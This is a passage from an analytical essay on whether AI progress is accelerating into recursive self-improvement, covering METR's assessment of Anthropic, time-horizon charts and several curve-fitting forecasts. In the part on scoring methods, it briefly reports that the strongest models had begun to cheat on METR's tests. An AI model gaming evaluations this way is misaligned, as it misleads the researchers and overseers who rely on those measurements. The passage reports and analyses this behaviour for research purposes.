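How drastic the growth is depends almost entirely on the floor, the shortest time a round can take. If the floor were six months, rounds would stop getting shorter in July 2030, and the following year would bring only a fourfold increase. A floor of a year would limit growth to one doubling a year. A forecaster therefore needs to know how quickly a new system can design, train and test its successor. The early part of the curve doesn't show this, because all three versions are identical until the start of 2030.

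Ord expects an explosion to go through similar phases. Growth starts out exponential at the pace of human research, speeds up as machines take over, then settles into a much faster exponential, which eventually flattens as ability approaches some ceiling. That ceiling could be far below the limits of intelligence, because machines might first run out of training data for some skills or reach the limits of current chips or neural networks. He also warns that the lack of a vertical asymptote should not be reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress each year, but the curve would keep the same basic shape.

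### Whether the loop sustained itself in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI development was to the point where progress would keep accelerating even if the number of people and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score.

Their calculation has three parts:

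1. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a system of given ability, had roughly tripled each year. Research effort had also roughly tripled each year. So a 1% increase in effort went with about a 1% increase in efficiency.
2. One more ECI point requires about 15% more efficiency.
3. The loop is therefore self-sustaining if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 15% in return.

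To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's own engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold to reach it, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

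The result is less secure than the gap suggests, because the first step depends on how quickly algorithmic efficiency grows, and the paper lists several estimates of that rate. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, with research effort still tripling, the threshold would rise to about 18%. If it grew tenfold, as one 2026 estimate has it, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the same 9% would be enough to sustain the loop. With the paper's preferred figures, λ and β in Jones's equation are equal, which is the borderline case in the table above. Ord thinks it is extremely hard to predict what a process will do when rough measurements put it near the border.

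The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would be the same, but the last four points would each have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the figure has been rising. It might rise because each further task that people hand over to AI speeds up research more than the one before, as long as the remaining tasks don't get slower. If AI does half of all research work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 95% twenty times.

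OpenAI's figures show that its own research had not reached that point. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. The company says people are still central to the work.

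A survey in the same report gives a rough check on the fourfold estimate. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's staff to keep coding agents for three months. If the remaining 60% with agents can do as much as the whole team could without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is well below four, though the survey covered a different company and asked a hypothetical question. Both surveys and OpenAI's success rates are self-reported.

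Cunningham and colleagues distinguish, much as Chalmers did, between the abilities that improve AI and the abilities that matter to everyone else. AI may get better very quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, and use those gains to improve itself further. Meanwhile, it may get better only slowly at work that is hard to grade. Even the fast improvement may come in spurts. Software that already runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency can at most become twice as efficient, however intelligent the AI working on it.

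### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The writer Naam (2026) was sceptical of recursive self-improvement, the usual name for AI improving AI, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, published on 27 September. The public evidence then came mostly from AI companies' own figures. On 5 November METR, an independent group that assesses risks from AI, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, during which it saw internal test scores and interviewed staff.

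According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR plotted the scores of every model Anthropic had built, including three unreleased ones. Around October 2025 the line became about twice as steep. METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, gives the central figure as 1.9 times.

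METR ruled out greater computing power as the cause of the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted so long. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. This is the weakest of its main findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. The investigators were independent of Anthropic, but outsiders cannot check how they reached the figure, and Rodriguez reports that METR admitted readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

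Anthropic had set itself a threshold close to what METR was measuring. The threshold is met when AI progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe it had met the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already done so. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation and was giving her own opinion. METR's range starts at 1.3, so its report doesn't establish whether the pace had doubled, but it makes Anthropic's August position look doubtful.

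The report also bears on Hanson's objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Știrile ProTV describes the finding more cautiously, as no conclusive evidence of major obstacles over the coming year, and adds METR's caveat that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the essential stages of training entirely by itself. A year of faster progress is some evidence that the easy gains had not run out by October 2026, but it is little evidence of what happens after several more doublings, when Hanson and Chollet would expect the difficulty to appear.

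Doubling the pace of research wouldn't amount to runaway growth either. If AI made research twice as fast and then stopped adding to the speed, progress would follow a steeper line for as long as the trend lasted. A self-sustaining loop would steepen the line repeatedly. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but one change in slope isn't enough to tell whether it will. A second change, without a matching increase in staff or computing power, would be much stronger evidence. It still wouldn't show how fast the process could eventually go, because that depends on the shortest possible generation time. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

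## Extrapolating the charts of AI progress since 2025

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore argue mostly from public charts, especially one that METR first published in March 2025, which plots the time horizon of leading AI models against their release dates. People have extrapolated it to outcomes ranging from a plateau to an infinite time horizon.

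### How METR makes each point

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR gets a time horizon from 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. METR times engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts in all, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks with too few usable attempts, it uses an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model then tries the tasks repeatedly, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the AI takes.

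METR fits a curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

Here α is the model's ability and β measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are zero when the chance of success is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). For example, if a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is four hours, which is halfway between one hour and 16 hours on a log scale.

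The chart shows every tenfold increase in horizon as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the steps are also equally hard by estimating each task's difficulty from the AI models' own successes and failures. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

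They don't dispute the exponential trend, since METR calculates the horizons without using release dates. But they see no reason longer tasks should follow the same pattern. Another flat stretch could also make a future jump look more impressive than it is.

### Three doubling times from one table

In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and recalculated its horizons. In the new table, horizons doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. To compare these trends, I started each one from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, and calculated when the horizon would reach a month of full-time work, or about 170 hours.

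| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

The doubling time is shorter in more recent periods, which would happen if growth were faster than exponential. It would also happen if the pace had changed just once, around 2024, when companies began training models to reason step by step. Economic historians have the same difficulty telling Hanson's steps from Kremer's curve.

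The choice of tasks also affects the slope of the line. On METR's old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. On the new set, its estimates were 35% and 57% lower for two versions of GPT-4 and 55% higher for GPT-5, which made the line steeper.

Errors in the human times affect the slope less than they affect the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertain estimates and failed human attempts, and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling every human time would double every horizon but leave the slope unchanged. An error changes the slope only if it varies with task length. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, because METR may have recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks.

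### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it keeps the chart, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The longest of these tasks took people about 30 hours, and the strongest models failed very few of them. To measure a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Without them, the horizon is an extrapolation from shorter tasks.

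Suppose a model completes 80% of 16-hour tasks and 96% of one-hour tasks. Extending the fitted line puts its horizon at about 140 hours. If the model did worse on the one-hour tasks, completing only 92% of them, the line would fall more gently and the horizon would rise to about 610 hours.

Time horizons also depend on how runs are scored. In June 2026 METR used three scoring methods for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, none of which it considered robust. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the strongest models had begun to cheat, undermining the tests. The horizon is longer if cheated runs count as successes rather than failures. The highest of the three values is at least about 24 times the lowest, a difference of roughly four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

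In November METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The new tasks give strong models more chances to fail, but METR has had to estimate how long they would take people. Errors in those estimates would affect only the long end of the chart, where they could change the slope.

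### A finite-time singularity fitted to the chart

In August 2025, soon after METR had measured GPT-5, a forum post claimed that a hyperbola fitted the chart better than an exponential. Its formula was:

H = C / (t_s − t)^q

H is the time horizon, t_s is the date when it becomes infinite, and C is a constant. The exponent q sets how abruptly the curve turns upwards. In the notation used for population, p = 1 + 1/q, so q = 1 gives p = 2, and a very large q makes the curve almost exponential. The author took the formula from the physics of phase transitions, where q is usually around 1.

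The post gave a date for each of five exponents. The last column is the time between reaching month-long tasks and reaching infinity.

| q | Infinite horizon | Has it passed? | From month-long tasks to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | Yes | 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | Yes | 32 days |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | Yes | 111 days |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | No | 225 days |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | No | 362 days |

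The author thought q should be no higher than 3, because an AI that could do month-long tasks ought to be within a few months of doing tasks of any length. So all the dates the author considered plausible for an infinite horizon have passed, including one two days after von Foerster's date for an infinite population. With an infinite horizon, AI would succeed at least half the time at tasks of any length. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half the time at research tasks that take people two to four hours.

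The claim about the fit had failed long before the dates passed. Another forum user found that the code fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and then compared both curves with the original horizons. A 10% error is 12 minutes on a two-hour horizon but less than half a second on a four-second one, so when we measure errors in minutes, which curve fits better depends on the last few models. With logarithms, a 10% error counts the same for every model.

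Fitting the exponential with the method the post had used for the hyperbola cut its total error from 1.29 to 0.11, compared with 0.21 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The exponential also fit better when both curves were fitted to logarithms. The original author agreed and corrected the post.

There had been a hint of this in the original results. The hyperbola's fit kept improving until q reached 40, which makes p equal to 1.025, so the best-fitting hyperbola was close to an exponential.

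The critic found that a double exponential and an S-curve fitted about as well as the exponential. The double exponential predicts much faster growth later, while the S-curve predicts much slower growth. The exponential's better fit compared with the hyperbola was therefore a reason to use it for short forecasts, but not for long ones.

### Pedersen's Tuesday in 2034

The blogger Pedersen (2026) joked about extrapolating AI progress in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, which includes a countdown precise to the millisecond. He fitted a hyperbola to each of five measures: scores on the knowledge test MMLU, the number of tokens (pieces of text) per dollar, the time between major model releases, the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

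For each measure, Pedersen fitted a hyperbola, moved the date at which it reaches infinity progressively later, and checked how well it fit. Data that curved upwards should fit best at some finite date, while the fit to linear data should keep improving as the date moved later, because a hyperbola with a very distant pole is almost straight over a short period. Only the data on papers had a finite best date, a Tuesday in 2034. Pedersen later corrected three wrong MMLU scores, but this did not change the date because the papers alone had determined it.

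He concluded that machines were improving at a steady rate while people's excitement about them accelerated. He took the date to mark when people lose the ability to make coherent collective decisions about AI, and he thought layoffs, slow legislation and political backlash showed that this loss had already begun.

The first half of the conclusion depends heavily on how he prepared the data. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so they could never follow a hyperbola for long. He took the logarithm of tokens per dollar, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. Copilot had only two data points, and a hyperbola with two adjustable numbers can fit any two points exactly.

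The papers don't show hyperbolic growth either. Pedersen's test compares a hyperbola with a straight line, so any curve that bends upwards, including an exponential, can pass it. Fitting a hyperbola to the balance of a savings account that pays 5% interest would also give a best date for infinity, roughly 40 years after the middle of the record. Pedersen admitted that the curve might flatten once the excitement faded.

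### The curves behind AI 2027

A more serious forecast used a curve with the same kind of pole. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes AI automating its own development within a few years. One of the models behind it extended METR's chart to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to an exponential and about 40% to the curve with the pole, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They then sped up both curves to account for AI helping with research.

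In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long criticism of the model and its code. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, all the doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. (In the forum post's formula, this corresponds to q of about 6.6.) The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes, for tasks completed 80% of the time. If it had started from 15 nanoseconds, the curve would have taken 44 months to reach 15 minutes and one more month to reach infinity.

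The forecasters' reasons for the curve included the recent speed-up in METR's data and the idea that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The physicist objected that these were at best reasons to expect some acceleration, which many curves show. The physicist fitted two such curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers, and the fits looked almost the same. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

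The physicist then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data to trust, but endorsed none of them. The curves' predictions for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The forecasters had also published a graph that seemed to show their curve passing neatly through METR's points, but one of them confirmed that their model had not produced the curve.

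Kokotajlo and a co-author replied that the physicist had found real mistakes, and paid a $500 reward for them. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. At first they said the criticism would not move their median date significantly, then added that it might. They also asked what better model people should use, arguing that anyone making plans has to guess how likely different futures are. The physicist answered that people should choose plans that would work under a wide range of outcomes.

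I think both sides are partly right. People need some view of the odds to make plans, and a rough model at least makes its assumptions visible. But the pole at 45 months came from the assumption that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, which 11 data points could neither establish nor rule out.

### The S-curve forecast

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to the 15 leading models in METR's data, the latest from November 2025. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* put the curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, at 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve and put the inflection point far in the future.

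The paper reports a mean squared error of 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison has the same problem as the one in the forum post. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. The errors are calculated on the horizons, as in Ge and colleagues' fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's.

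Ge and colleagues explain a slowdown by treating ability as a product of two technologies, the basic language model and the training that teaches it to reason, each with its own S-curve. As one levels off, the other can keep total ability growing. They estimate inflection points of November 2024 for the basic model and June 2026 for reasoning. After that, preventing a plateau would take another breakthrough. Kurzweil also describes progress as a succession of S-curves, but Ge and colleagues don't share his confidence that a new one will always arrive.

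The simple S-curve failed almost at once. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's inflection date with a horizon of about 140 minutes on METR's old tasks, so its ceiling must have been below about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the month the paper appeared, had a horizon of about 12 hours on the new tasks.

METR's long-run exponential was too low as well. Doubling the new estimate for GPT-5, 214 minutes, every seven months gives about six and a half hours by February 2026. The two-part model gave nearly the same forecasts as METR's exponential until July 2026, so it was also too low in February. It could still be right about a later slowdown, but by the summer the leading models had exceeded the range that METR could measure reliably.

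In May 2026 Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gave the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" (a sigmoid is an S-curve). Third place went to United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline slowing soon. Alexander agreed that every exponential must end, but pointed out that it need not end while someone is studying it. His criticism is a little unfair to Ge and colleagues, who said they were offering a plausible alternative to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, and called continued exponential growth plausible too. But they also wrote that the data did not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, and evidence from the next few months went against that claim.

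### Alexander's rule for predicting without a mechanism

Alexander thought the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For example, an epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when cases will level off. For a trend we don't understand at all, he recommended Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dated the current era of AI progress from 2019, so he expected the trend to last another seven years, with a 22% chance that it would last less than two.

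The 22% comes from a simple formula. If a trend has lasted for A years, the chance that it ends within the next x years is x/(A + x), here 2/9. Seven years is the median, since 7/(7 + 7) is a half. (The average under this formula is infinite, because a few trends last for an extremely long time.)

The formula assumes that we come across the trend at a random moment in its life and know nothing else about it. But people tend to notice a quantity when its growth is most dramatic, as Chislenko complained in 1998. Forecasters also know something about AI, such as how much companies plan to spend on data centres.

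The answer also depends on the start date. If the present trend began with the faster doubling of 2024, it would be a little over two years old in May 2026, and the chance of its ending within two more years would be nearly half. The trend could also end by speeding up. Alexander's rule is a reasonable objection to unexplained predictions of an immediate plateau, but it doesn't favour a steady exponential over a faster curve.

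Forecasters who extend trends can also be too cautious. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a different kind of time horizon, for problems that a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same project had predicted a horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the test problems, which is also why METR's highest values are rough.

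### Hours, points and the choice of tasks

Whether AI progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the units used to measure it. Felten made this point in a post for Princeton CITP in early 2018. For more than thirty years, computing power had grown exponentially and chess algorithms had improved at a similar pace, yet the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen linearly. Felten suggested that designing better machines might work the same way. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows roughly in proportion to T log T over time T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

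Felten's example is a reason not to assume that exponential inputs bring exponential results. But when Elo ratings rise linearly, the odds of winning grow exponentially, so we can't tell from the example whether a machine's ability to design its successor grows more like the rating or the odds.

METR's data can appear as a straight line or an exponential curve, depending on whether the chart shows ability or time horizon. Because the horizon is 2^(α/β), it doubles whenever ability α rises by β points. If ability rises by the same number of points every year, the horizon grows exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian plotted their own scores for AI ability, and after rescaling, the plot was almost identical to METR's chart of horizons on a logarithmic axis.

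The Epoch Capabilities Index also measures ability in points rather than by how long tasks take people. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. So one chart shows a steady climb while the other shows time horizons doubling every few months, and both can accurately describe the same models.

If the index starts rising twice as fast, the horizon's doubling time should halve, and both charts will bend despite their different units. Whether they have bent depends on which models we include. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That is hard to argue once unreleased models are included. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the company's pace had nearly doubled, and The Indian Express'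 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate. Even an increase to 1.5 times the old rate would visibly bend the charts, but it would not indicate a pole.

The choice of tasks makes an even bigger difference. In November 2026, Mowshowitz put the speed-up in AI research several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, while Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI was far behind it. Naam used OpenAI's data on real research work. In that data, the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to mark the answers.

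Four months of data from one company is not much, and staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down their success rate. But METR's November update also found a gap between tidy tasks and those that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and its researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing tests is part of AI research, so AI could keep doubling its time horizon on automatically marked tasks and still be unable to do all of AI research.
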